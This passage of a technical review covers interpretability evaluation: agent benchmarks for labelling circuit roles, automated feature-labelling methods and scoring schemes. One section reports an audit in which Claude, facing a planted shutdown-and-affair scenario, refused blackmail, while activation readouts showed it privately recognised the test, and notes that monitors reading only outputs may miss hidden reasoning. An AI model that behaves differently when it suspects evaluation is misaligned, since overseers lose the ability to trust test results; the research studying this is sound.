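The second goal trains the new network to pass the interchange test. Suppose the new network reads c, x, a, but its MLP layer's output comes from a run on x, x, a. In the template, is_x would now be 1, 1, 0, so the new network must output 1, 1, 2/3. Without the third goal, components outside the circuit may do part of the computation, as Gupta and colleagues found when they trained networks without it.

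In the trained version of the running-fraction network, the MLP in layer 0 computes is_x and head 1.2 computes the average. Khan and colleagues traced every component to its variable and wrote the labels by hand.

Several checks support the circuits. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until they met both replacement goals on all validation inputs. Geng and colleagues ran ten of the benchmark's circuits in isolation and found that they reproduced 97.33% to 100% of the full models' answers on new prompts. In some models, however, zero ablation revealed components outside the circuit that affected the output. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

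For role labels, a more important limitation is that the training compares only outputs. It forces the layer 0 MLP to carry something that works like is_x, but it doesn't check how head 1.2 divides its attention, so any reference claim about attention comes from the program.

The circuits are also very small, averaging 1.94 components with a maximum of ten, and each network performs only one task. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) suggests that language models could also supply test cases by writing a network's weights and describing every unit. These networks would be useful for testing interpretability methods only if their weights came to look more like trained ones.

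### Five tags

Each reference label has a tag and a short note. For example, the MLP in the running-fraction network has the tag "indicator" and a note that it computes whether each token is "x". The examples in the table are simplified.

| Tag | Component type | What it does | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | MLP layer | Detects a property of a token | Is this token "x"? | 15 |
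| Mapper | MLP layer | Transforms each position's value separately | Double each number | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP layer | Combines two or more earlier results | Divide one count by another | 33 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions | Fraction of tokens that are "x" | 32 |
| Router | Attention head | Moves a token to another position | Copy the previous token | 11 |

Khan and colleagues designed the tags for this benchmark, not as a general classification of what transformer components do.

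### How the agent works

The agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), sees a few examples of the task's inputs and outputs and a list of the components, but not the program. Haklay and colleagues' agent had four fixed tools, whereas HyVE writes its own Python code, with helper functions for ablation, patching and interchange tests. It studies one component at a time:

1. It inspects the component's activations or attention patterns.
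2. It proposes a hypothesis about the role.
3. It designs and runs an intervention to test the hypothesis, and decides whether the result supports it.

If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, with a maximum of three. It receives the five tags only after it has studied every component. It then picks a tag for each one, describes its role in one sentence, and infers what task the whole network performs.

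With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, HyVE correctly labelled the MLP in the running-fraction network as a detector of "x". It found that the MLP's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other tokens, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. After proposing the label, it tested it by replacing the output at an "x" with the output at another token, and vice versa. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, so the network behaved almost as if the token itself had changed.

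### Tag accuracy and simple guessing

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE with four language models. All the scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Language model | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each tag belongs to only one type of component, and the agent knows whether it is studying a head or an MLP layer. It could therefore tag every MLP layer "mapper" and every head "aggregator" and be right for 72 + 32 = 104 of the 163 components, an accuracy of 0.64. Tagging every component "mapper" would be right for only 72, an accuracy of 0.44, so comparing all four models with that baseline makes them seem much better than guessing.

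Against this stricter baseline, Claude gets about 25 more components right and Qwen only about five more. The share of the possible improvement that a model achieves is

(accuracy − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64)

This is 42% for Claude, 34% for Gemini, 28% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Qwen (using the unrounded baseline). The comparison slightly favours the guessing rule, because the rule relies on information about which tags are most common. Still, an agent could reach a tag accuracy of 0.67 by doing little more than distinguishing heads from MLP layers.

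### Right tag, wrong description

Description quality better tests whether the agent has found the specific role. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each description with the reference note and score it 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right). Khan and colleagues then halve the scores.

A tag names only a category, so a description can be completely wrong and still fit it. If an agent claimed that the MLP in the running-fraction network detects "c" instead of "x", "indicator" would still be the right tag. The scores suggest that such errors are common. Claude's correctly tagged components could have an average description score of at most 0.58/0.79 = 0.73, even if all its wrongly tagged ones scored zero. For Qwen, the limit is 0.25/0.67 = 0.37.

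The agent made a milder error about head 1.2. It correctly said that the head collects is_x from earlier positions and computes the running fraction, which fits the tag "aggregator". But it added that the head attends preferentially to positions with an "x". Khan and colleagues count the description as only partly right, because in the program the head attends equally to all the positions so far.

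The training didn't check the attention pattern, but simple arithmetic supports the known roles. If the head copied is_x but gave each "x" twice as much attention as any other token, its output after "c, x" would be 2/3 instead of 1/2, and no later component in the circuit could correct it.

The agent proposed testing this head by replacing its output with its average and checking whether the effect varied with the running fraction. That tests whether the network needs the head to compute the fraction, but it could not have exposed the mistake, because a head with equal attention and one that favoured "x" could both pass. Comparing the head's attention to "c" and "x" would have tested the claim directly.

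### Keeping the lower of two scores

When the judges disagree, Khan and colleagues keep the lower score. They argue that giving credit for a false mechanism does more harm than giving too little credit for an incomplete one. If one judge gives the description of head 1.2 a 2 and the other gives it a 1 after noticing the mistake about attention, the final score is 1/2 = 0.5, whereas averaging would give 0.75.

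The rule also limits any bias judges have towards their own outputs, because a judge can't raise its own model's score unless the other judge agrees. GPT-5.4 accepted 73% of its own task descriptions, while Gemini accepted 67% of them. Gemini accepted 90% of its own, while GPT-5.4 accepted 85% of Gemini's.

Under the rule of taking the lower of the two judges' scores, one judge's mistake is enough to mark down a correct description. If each judge independently made this mistake on 10% of correct descriptions, the lower score would be wrong for 19% of them. Averaging the scores instead would have moderately raised the range of description quality, from 0.25–0.59 to about 0.28–0.64, and Claude and Gemini would have tied for first place.

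To check the judges, two computer science graduate students rated 68 descriptions without knowing which model had written them. The students' agreement was 0.83, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises larger disagreements more. Agreement between the lower human score and the lower judge score was 0.76. For the task descriptions, these figures were 0.96 and 0.80. The judges therefore apply the scale much as people do. This check doesn't test whether the reference labels are correct, since the students used the same ones.

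### Where the agents fail

Khan and colleagues also rated the steps that led to the descriptions. The first two columns below show average human ratings from 0 to 2 on 17 components, and the last shows the share of code runs across the whole benchmark that finished without an error.

| Language model | Hypothesis follows from observations | Plan tests the hypothesis | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|
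| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

The three stronger models rarely had trouble forming a hypothesis. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Claude's code usually worked, but its tests were often indirect or incomplete. Common programming errors included arrays of the wrong shape, misused helper functions, and positions that were off by one because of the marker at the start of the input. Better tools could prevent many of these errors, but they wouldn't fix a test that can't distinguish between competing hypotheses. The ratings of the plans are less reliable than the other human ratings, since the two raters' agreement on them was only 0.37.

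To see how much testing helps, Khan and colleagues removed the validation step and used each component's initial hypothesis.

| Language model | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.83 → 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.63 → 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

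Validation raised the scores of Claude and Gemini, but both models kept most of their score without it. An agent can therefore earn most of the available credit without testing any of its claims. Khan and colleagues stress that they removed the step only as a diagnostic, and that nobody should accept a description as a mechanism without a causal test. An ordinary network has no reference labels to compare with, so the test matters much more there than these differences suggest.

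Task accuracy is even weaker evidence about roles, because an agent can often infer the task from the examples. HyVE is instructed to favour the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same Claude model on 31 of the tasks. It matched HyVE's task accuracy of 0.767, although it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four.

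Component roles may be partly guessable too. An agent that knows a circuit has one MLP layer followed by one attention head, and sees the input c, x, a produce the output 0, 1/2, 1/3, could propose the right roles without running an experiment. Khan and colleagues left out the IOI networks because models might remember that circuit, but models might also remember the running-fraction program, which has been public since Lindner and colleagues used it in 2023.

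### Adding three numbers in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that completes sums such as "A+B+C=" in Llama 3 8B, a language model that Meta trained in the ordinary way. Mamidanna and colleagues published the circuit in 2025, after the reported training cut-offs of the three models tested, so those models were less likely to have memorised it.

The published work didn't give every component a role, so Khan and colleagues determined the roles with their own interventions. They used 99 sums that Llama answered correctly, and deliberately included four components whose output points towards the answer but which the model doesn't need.

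| Component | Reference role | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Carries A to the last position | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | Carries B to the last position | 37% |
| Head 15.3 | Carries C to the last position | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for C | 98% |
| Head 16.1 | Second backup for C | No drop |
| MLP 20 | Builds features used in the calculation | 74% |
| MLP 29 | Points towards the answer, but isn't needed | 100% |
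| MLP 31 | Points towards the answer, but isn't needed | 99% |
| Head 26.3 | Points towards the answer, but isn't needed | 100% |
| Head 28.18 | Points towards the answer, but isn't needed | 100% |

MLP 31 shows how misleading such a signal can be. Removing the layer changes almost nothing, and its output points towards the individual numbers and the sums of pairs as well as the answer. Yet when Khan and colleagues applied the logit lens to that output, the right answer was among the top five tokens for 57% of the sums. An analyst who saw only this result could reasonably label the layer "writes the answer".

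Three people rated the agents' descriptions, and the majority decided:

| Language model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini gave the best descriptions on the small networks but did by far the worst here. Khan and colleagues report that it often took a component's position signals or correlation with the answer as evidence that the component caused the answer. Only four of the ten components are redundant, so it must also have misdescribed at least three of the six that do have a causal role.

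HyVE's standard prompt may have contributed to the errors. It describes all the listed components as causally relevant, which would have been misleading for the four redundant ones if Khan and colleagues kept this wording for Llama. But the other two models generally labelled these components correctly as redundant.

Claude corrected its label for head 16.1 after testing it. The head attends mostly to C, so Claude first proposed that it was a main carrier of C. Removing the head didn't lower accuracy, so Claude rejected that hypothesis. It then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with heads 15.3 and 15.31, which did lower accuracy. In Khan and colleagues' own measurements, accuracy was 41% with only 15.3 and 15.31 removed and 12% with all three removed.

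This is only one circuit, and its reference labels, like published labels, depend on the researchers' own experiments. But the difference between Claude and Gemini is large, and no one could have predicted it from their nearly identical description scores on the small networks.

### Newer models on a related task

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents had to search 131,072 features in Gemma 2 9B for the one that best represented a given concept, such as Portuguese text. Their choices were then compared with features chosen by experts.

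The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for choosing features that are active on the concept but not on similar texts, close to the experts' 98.92. The gap was much larger for steering, where the best agent scored 31.47 and the experts 57.75. The steering score measures how well the model's output expresses the concept when the feature is added to its activations. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements.

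Newer agents are therefore still better at finding what accompanies a concept than what produces it. Gemini's mistake on the Llama circuit was similar. But choosing a feature for a known concept is a different task from working out the role of a known component, so these scores can't be compared directly with HyVE's.

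## Feature labels: what activates a feature and what it does

Tan and colleagues' agents started with a concept and looked for a matching feature. Feature labelling instead starts with a feature and describes its role. There are far too many features for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels.

Many of these features come from sparse autoencoders, which Kissane and colleagues applied to the IOI task. The encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the decoder rebuilds the activation x from the features' directions:

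x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, and b is a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity, which keeps most features at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, eight months after the company's first results on a one-layer transformer.

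A feature has two sides, like the QK and OV sides of an attention head. The encoder determines when the feature is active, and vᵢ determines what the feature adds to the activation. A label can be right about one side and wrong about the other.

### Labels written from activating texts

In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each one, GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated the neuron and described what they had in common. GPT-4 then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the label alone. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations on ten passages, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Researchers now label most autoencoder features in much the same way.

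In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neuron labels with a score of at least 0.8, a level that only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. They treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label covers and nothing else. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted the label (the precision), and only 50% of the words and phrases that activated them fitted it (the recall). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also to part of a sentence about Philadelphia.

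The original score easily misses such errors. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

Huang and colleagues also ran interchange tests. If some neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model output 2001. The researchers selected neurons by their labels, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, the neurons selected by label had about as much effect as random ones. Neurons selected by number labels had more effect than random ones, but far less than those selected by activation.

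No single neuron changed the model's answer in these tests, but this is weak evidence against the labels, as the similar result for single heads was in the IOI task. The comparison with selection by activation is stronger evidence, because it shows that the same layers contained groups of neurons with a clear effect and that selecting neurons by label didn't find them.

Other labels are too vague to test. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta.

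### An input check and an output check

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, automated a check for each side of a feature. The input check asks whether the label predicts when the feature is active:

1. A language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't.
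2. The researchers run all ten through the network and record the feature's highest activation in each.
3. The label passes if the average is higher for the first five.

The output check asks whether the label describes what the feature does to the network's text:

1. The researchers give the network an open-ended prompt such as "I think" and hold the feature at a high value while the network writes up to 25 tokens. Three prompts and four strengths produce 12 texts.
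2. They do the same for two other features, chosen at random.
3. A judge model reads the label and the three sets of texts, and picks the set that fits best. The label passes if the judge picks the right set, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

Suppose a feature is active after phrases such as "Bake for" and "Simmer for", and raises the scores of numbers. A language model that sees only the activating passages labels it "cooking instructions". This label passes the input check, because the feature's average activation is, say, 6.2 on sentences about cooking and 0.1 on the others. But when the researchers amplify the feature, the network writes "I think 20 30 45 10". The judge compares this text with two other sets, about farm animals and court cases, and picks the farm animals as the closest match to cooking, so the label fails the output check. The label "numbers" would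 probably pass the output check but fail the input check, because most sentences that contain numbers don't activate the feature. An accurate label would be "raises numbers after cooking instructions".

The input check is lenient. If the five activating sentences give 8, 0, 0, 0 and 0, their average is 1.6, and the label passes even though four of its five predictions failed. The neutral sentences are also unlikely to be about similar topics, so the label "bread recipes" would pass. Huang and colleagues' precision and recall are stricter tests for labels that are too broad or too narrow.

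The output check shows what a feature does when researchers hold it at a high value at every position, which may differ from what it does in normal use. An accurate label can also fail the check if the feature's role doesn't show up as a topic in the text. For example, a feature that redirected a later head's attention, as the S-inhibition heads do, would be hard for the judge to recognise.

### Labels written from outputs

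Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of giving a language model the evidence for a label:

| Method | What the language model sees |
|---|---|
| MaxAct | Passages on which the feature is most active |
| VocabProj | The tokens that the feature's direction raises and lowers most, calculated from the weights |
| TokenChange | The tokens whose logits change most when the feature is amplified on random snippets of text |

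The tests covered about 12,000 features from Gemma 2 2B, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. MaxAct usually did better on the input check, and the other two methods usually did better on the output check, with gaps of up to 15% to 30%. A researcher who compared the methods on only one check would therefore pick a method that is often much worse on the other.

Combining the evidence gave the best results overall. On Gemma 2, the combinations improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both checks. Giving the language model all the raw evidence at once generally worked better for the input check, while joining the three finished labels worked better for the output check. The main exception was a refined version of MaxAct that writes several labels and keeps the one that best predicts the activations. It had the highest input score on Llama's neurons, as expected, since it selects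 labels for almost what the input check measures.

The output scores themselves were modest, at best around 66% for features in the residual stream and 45% to 50% for features in MLP layers. If the judge recognises the right set in a share p of cases and guesses in the rest, the expected score is

score = p + (1 − p)/3

A score of 66% then corresponds to p = 49%, and scores of 45% to 50% correspond to p = 18% to 25%. A wrong label doesn't explain every failure, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that MLP features are harder to steer and describe the output check as fairly noisy.

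They also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both checks. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the cooking example, and for another 23% the VocabProj label was a more general version of the MaxAct one. The labels of the remaining 13% had no clear relation. For one of these features, one label was about notable places, organisations and events, and the other was about self-reflection and purpose. A feature can therefore have two different labels that each pass both checks.

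VocabProj and TokenChange describe a feature through tokens, so they work poorly for roles that words don't easily express, such as marking a position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also didn't distinguish between concepts that a feature promotes and concepts that it suppresses. A feature that suppresses "love", as head 10.7 does after "All's fair in love and", could therefore get the same label as one that promotes it.

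These two methods don't need any activating text, so they can be used on features that seem "dead" because nothing in the available text activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,600 prompts for each of a sample of such features, based on the two methods' tokens and labels, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. This is good evidence that the activated features weren't dead, but weak evidence for their labels, because activation on just one of the 1,600 prompts counted as a success.

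### Training the labeller on activations

In these methods, the checks come after the labels and don't improve the model that writes them. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, used the feature's activations as a training signal instead:

1. They insert the feature's direction vᵢ into an early layer of a language model, at a placeholder in a prompt that asks what the feature represents. They first train the model to reproduce labels from Neuronpedia, a public database.
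2. The model proposes several labels for each of a new set of features. Another language model writes texts to fit each label, and the label's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces.
3. They train the model to prefer the label with the highest score to one with a clearly lower score, then repeat steps 2 and 3 once.

Neuronpedia's label for one feature was about code and web development in general, and a text written to fit it didn't activate the feature at all. SAEExplainer's label named the programming language Dart and several of its libraries, and a text written to fit that label produced an activation of 135.5, well above the listed maximum of 80.6.

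He and colleagues used the same two checks on two layers in each of three models (Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B). These are the averages over the six layers:

| Source of the labels | Input check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles, an earlier method that also reads vectors | 49.7% | 60.2% |
| Neuronpedia, with GPT-4o mini | 57.3% | 59.2% |
| Neuronpedia, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.2% | 62.2% |
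| Neuronpedia, with GPT-5 | 70.6% | 62.5% |
| SAEExplainer | 73.5% | 67.1% |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 raised the input score by 13 points but the output score by only 3. A stronger model is better at describing the activating texts, but those texts may contain little information about what the feature does.

On average, SAEExplainer scored highest on both checks, although its training reward was based only on activations. It may do better on the output check because it takes vᵢ, the feature's output direction, as input. That can't be the whole explanation, because Activation Oracles also take vectors as input and scored about the same as the default Neuronpedia labels. In one layer of Gemma 2 27B, all five sources scored between 33% and 40% on the output check, hardly better than guessing.

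The reward could also favour labels that are too narrow. It counts only the highest activation, so a label that names one strong trigger can earn the full reward even if the feature has many others. He et al. describe their labels as causally faithful. Their activation scores support this for how the text causes the activation, but don't measure what the activation then causes.

### Neurons again

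Huang and colleagues doubted that single neurons were the right parts to label, but some researchers returned to single neurons in late 2026. That October, Cammarata, one of Bills's co-authors, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata blamed much of the earlier confusion on weak tools and on design flaws in one early image model, and presented the argument as a working hypothesis.

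In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by both what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

This is better evidence for neurons as useful units than anything Huang and colleagues found, but it doesn't contradict their results. Steering adds a neuron's output direction at a strength the researcher chooses, whereas an interchange test uses values from the neuron's normal operation. Shone and Dunlap also chose neurons that suited their purpose, so their results are little evidence of how accurate a typical automated label is.

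### Turning activations into text for monitoring

Some newer tools describe a model's whole activation at one position, without labelling each feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation match the original.

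The training doesn't explicitly reward the descriptions for being true. A false detail could survive if it helped the second model rebuild the activation, or didn't interfere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training. They used the tool in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and corroborated their findings with independent methods.

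In one test from the audit, Claude learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. Claude refused to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned that it might be in a test. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs more than 5% of the time that Claude recognised a test, but in most of them Claude hardly ever said so.

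Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. A more cautious interpretation is that the descriptions reveal information in the activations. As with the classifiers in Quirke's experiments, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. To find out whether recognising a test changed Claude's answer, researchers would have to alter the part of the activation that represents this recognition and see whether the answer changed.

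*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic wants such tools now. The company's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how networks work, but has shifted towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only its outputs and written reasoning could miss more.

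A description that reliably accompanies unwanted behaviour can be enough for monitoring, even if it doesn't identify the cause. Lindsey also wants to use interpretability to find the root causes of such behaviour, which requires evidence about what the activations do. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

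## How component and role scores can be combined

The wrong or doubtful roles in the cases so far fall into six kinds. For each kind, the table gives an example, a check that detects the error, and checks that can miss it.

| Error | Example | Detected by | Can be missed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | Name movers called S-inhibition heads, and vice versa | Patching one group and measuring the other's attention | Ablation, weight-swap test |
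| Role too narrow | "Negative name mover" for heads that suppress many words besides names | Prompts from outside the original task | Tests on the original prompts |
| Wrong sign | "Carries the task" for heads that work against the right answer | Ablating those heads alone and recording the direction of the effect | Ablating the whole set, ranking heads by size of effect |
| Wrong content | "Writes the repeated name" for S-inhibition heads, which mostly signal its position | Interchange test on prompts where name and position conflict | Ablation, interchange tests that change both together |
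| Combination wrong | The matrix and coset accounts of the permutation networks | Proving a bound on accuracy from the explanation | Checks on single neurons |
| Role not settled | "Carries the operation" for a clock-time head in Qwen | Transfer test with a matched control | Ablation, decoding, restoring the head's own output |

Component recall and faithfulness detect none of these errors. Comparing labels with a reference catches swapped labels or a wrong sign, if the reference is right.

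Errors of combination are hard to score because every individual label can be right. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately created a similar situation by searching for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as circuits found for each task alone (0.92 and 0.60). But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit only 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. An analyst who took the mixed circuit for one mechanism could label every component correctly and still describe a computation that the model never performs.

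The same problem can arise within a task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and found a circuit for each version. Only 43 of 136 pairs of versions had circuits that each worked about as well on the other version as that version's own circuit did.

### Three scores

Suppose the reference circuit has R components. A method finds F of them and labels L of those correctly. Three simple scores are

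component recall = F / R

role accuracy = L / F

joint share = L / R

The joint share is the product of the other two. Suppose method A is the one that swapped the name-mover and S-inhibition labels in the IOI circuit, and method B includes fewer heads but mislabels none of them. Neither method includes heads from outside the circuit.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference heads found | 26 of 26 | 20 of 26 |
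| Heads labelled correctly | 19 | 20 |
| Component recall | **1.00** | 0.77 |
| Role accuracy | 0.73 | **1.00** |
| Joint share | 0.73 | **0.77** |

Method A has higher recall. Method B has higher role accuracy and also leads on the joint share, but only by one head. Role accuracy is easy to inflate, since a method that finds one head and labels it correctly scores 1.00.

None of the three scores penalises false components. Suppose method C lists all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and labels 21 of the 26 reference heads correctly. Its joint share is 0.81, the best of the three, even though 118 of its heads don't belong to the circuit. The F1 score corrects for this by including N, the number of components the method returned:

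F1 = 2L / (N + R)

This gives 38/52 = 0.73 for A, 40/46 = 0.87 for B and 42/170 = 0.25 for C.

### Missing a component or mislabelling it

The joint share penalises missed heads and mislabelled heads equally. Whether this is sensible depends on what the analysis is for.

A list of components can be useful even without roles. It can help someone decide which parts of a network to prune for a task, or where to start experiments. Quirke notes that for heads whose role the transfer tests didn't settle, knowing when the model needs them still suggests where to look next. Method A is better for both purposes. Editing a model usually takes more information. To improve a model by removing harmful heads, an engineer must at least know whether each head helps or hurts.

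If the purpose is to explain the model, a wrong label can be worse than none, since it can lead researchers to design the wrong experiments. Khan and colleagues come close to this view when they justify keeping the lower of two judges' scores, but they don't subtract points for wrong labels. A score that did so could be

(L − w·M) / R

where M is the number of mislabelled components and w is the penalty for each. With w = 1, A scores (19 − 7)/26 = 0.46 and B still scores 0.77.

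The penalty also determines when guessing pays. If a label has a probability p of being right, adding it changes the numerator by p − w(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if

p > w / (1 + w)

Without a penalty for wrong labels, a method should label every component, however weak the evidence. With w = 1, it should label only those it is more likely to get right than wrong. A method could then leave the role of Qwen's clock-time head blank without a penalty, and report only that the model needs the head while reading the question. Quirke recommends stating the evidence for every role claim, which would also help a scorer distinguish a tested label from a lucky guess.

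### Finding components and roles together

In *S³martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers shouldn't wait until they have found all the components to assign roles. They reason that a component matters because of what it does, so information about its role should help determine whether it belongs to the circuit.

Their method gives each attention head and MLP neuron three coefficients, which are trained to add up to one. They represent the probabilities that the component is unimportant, "passthrough" (it moves information with little change), or "functional" (it transforms information). Under this scheme, S-inhibition heads are passthrough and name movers are functional. Training alternates between updating which components matter and updating their roles.

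To assign a role, the method compares the similarities between tokens before and after the component acts:

change = ‖Sim(X) − Sim(Y)‖ / ‖Sim(X)‖

X is the component's input, Y is its output, and Sim lists the cosine similarity of every pair of different tokens. With two tokens, a similarity that goes from 0.8 to 0.7 gives a change of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, while one that goes from 0.8 to −0.2 gives 1/0.8 = 1.25. In the objective, the reward for the functional label is proportional to the change and the reward for the passthrough label is proportional to 1/change, so "passthrough" has the higher reward when the change is below 1 and "functional" when it is above 1.

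On the acronym task in GPT-2, removing the components that the method found reduced accuracy by 97.5%. The reduction was only 4.33% when Zheng and colleagues completed the search before assigning roles, and about 42% when they assigned roles first. With ordinary activation patching, the reduction was 54.67%, but with about 35 components removed instead of 60. Removing 60 random components had no effect, so the larger number of components alone doesn't explain the difference.

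This is good evidence that alternating finds components the model depends on, but much weaker evidence that the roles are right, since the labels don't affect the test. The variants also differ in both their training schedule and when they use roles. Repeating the alternating training with randomly assigned roles would show how much the role information contributes.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the labels with the published acronym circuit. The method found four of the circuit's eight heads and gave heads 1.0 and 11.4 the expected labels. Heads 8.11 and 10.10 each have two published roles, one passthrough and one functional, so either label would have matched. If all four count as correct, role accuracy is 1.00 and the joint share is 0.50, but the labels for 8.11 and 10.10 could not have been marked wrong.

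Two roles are also too few to detect many of the errors in the table. The method could detect a swap of name movers and S-inhibition heads, but not a swap of name movers and negative name movers, because both kinds of head are functional and the scheme does not account for the sign. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their roles are coarse and that the same component may receive different labels on different tasks.

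### Partial credit

Khan and colleagues give half marks to partly right descriptions, which is reasonable when the error is minor, but careless half marks can reverse a ranking. A lenient judge might give method A half a point for each of its seven exchanged labels, reasoning that both kinds of head help the model prefer "Mary". A's joint share would then rise to (19 + 3.5)/26 = 0.87, well above B's 0.77.

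Scoring the parts of a label separately can still give credit to a label that predicts the opposite of what a head does. Suppose a method calls head 10.7 a name mover. The head does attend to "Mary" and change the score of "Mary", but it lowers the score instead of raising it. The label would earn 0.67 for getting two of three parts right. A scorer could avoid this by giving no credit unless the direction is right.

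A label that is too narrow is a better candidate for partial credit. "Suppresses names" correctly predicts what head 10.7 does in IOI sentences but doesn't predict that it will suppress "love" in "All's fair in love and". The label's credit could be the share of test prompts, drawn from several tasks, on which it correctly predicts the head's effect. That score would depend heavily on the choice of prompts, because a test set of mostly IOI sentences would give the narrow label almost full credit.

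### Weighting components by effect

The scores so far count every component equally. To give more weight to those that matter most, let wᵢ be the size of component i's effect:

weighted joint share = (sum of wᵢ over correctly labelled components) / (sum of wᵢ over all reference components)

In an invented example, the eight backup name movers in the IOI circuit each have a weight of 0.1, since they matter mainly after an ablation, and the other 18 heads each have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 18.8. Method A mislabelled seven heads that each have a weight of 1, so it scores 11.8/18.8 = 0.63. Method B's score depends on which six heads it missed. If they were all backups, it scores 18.2/18.8 = 0.97, and if none were, it scores 12.8/18.8 = 0.68.

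The weights are hard to measure. Ablating one head at a time understates the importance of heads that can stand in for each other, such as the two negative name movers. Signed effects can also cancel out, as they did for the writers and cancellers. Using absolute values avoids this, as long as the role score still checks the sign.

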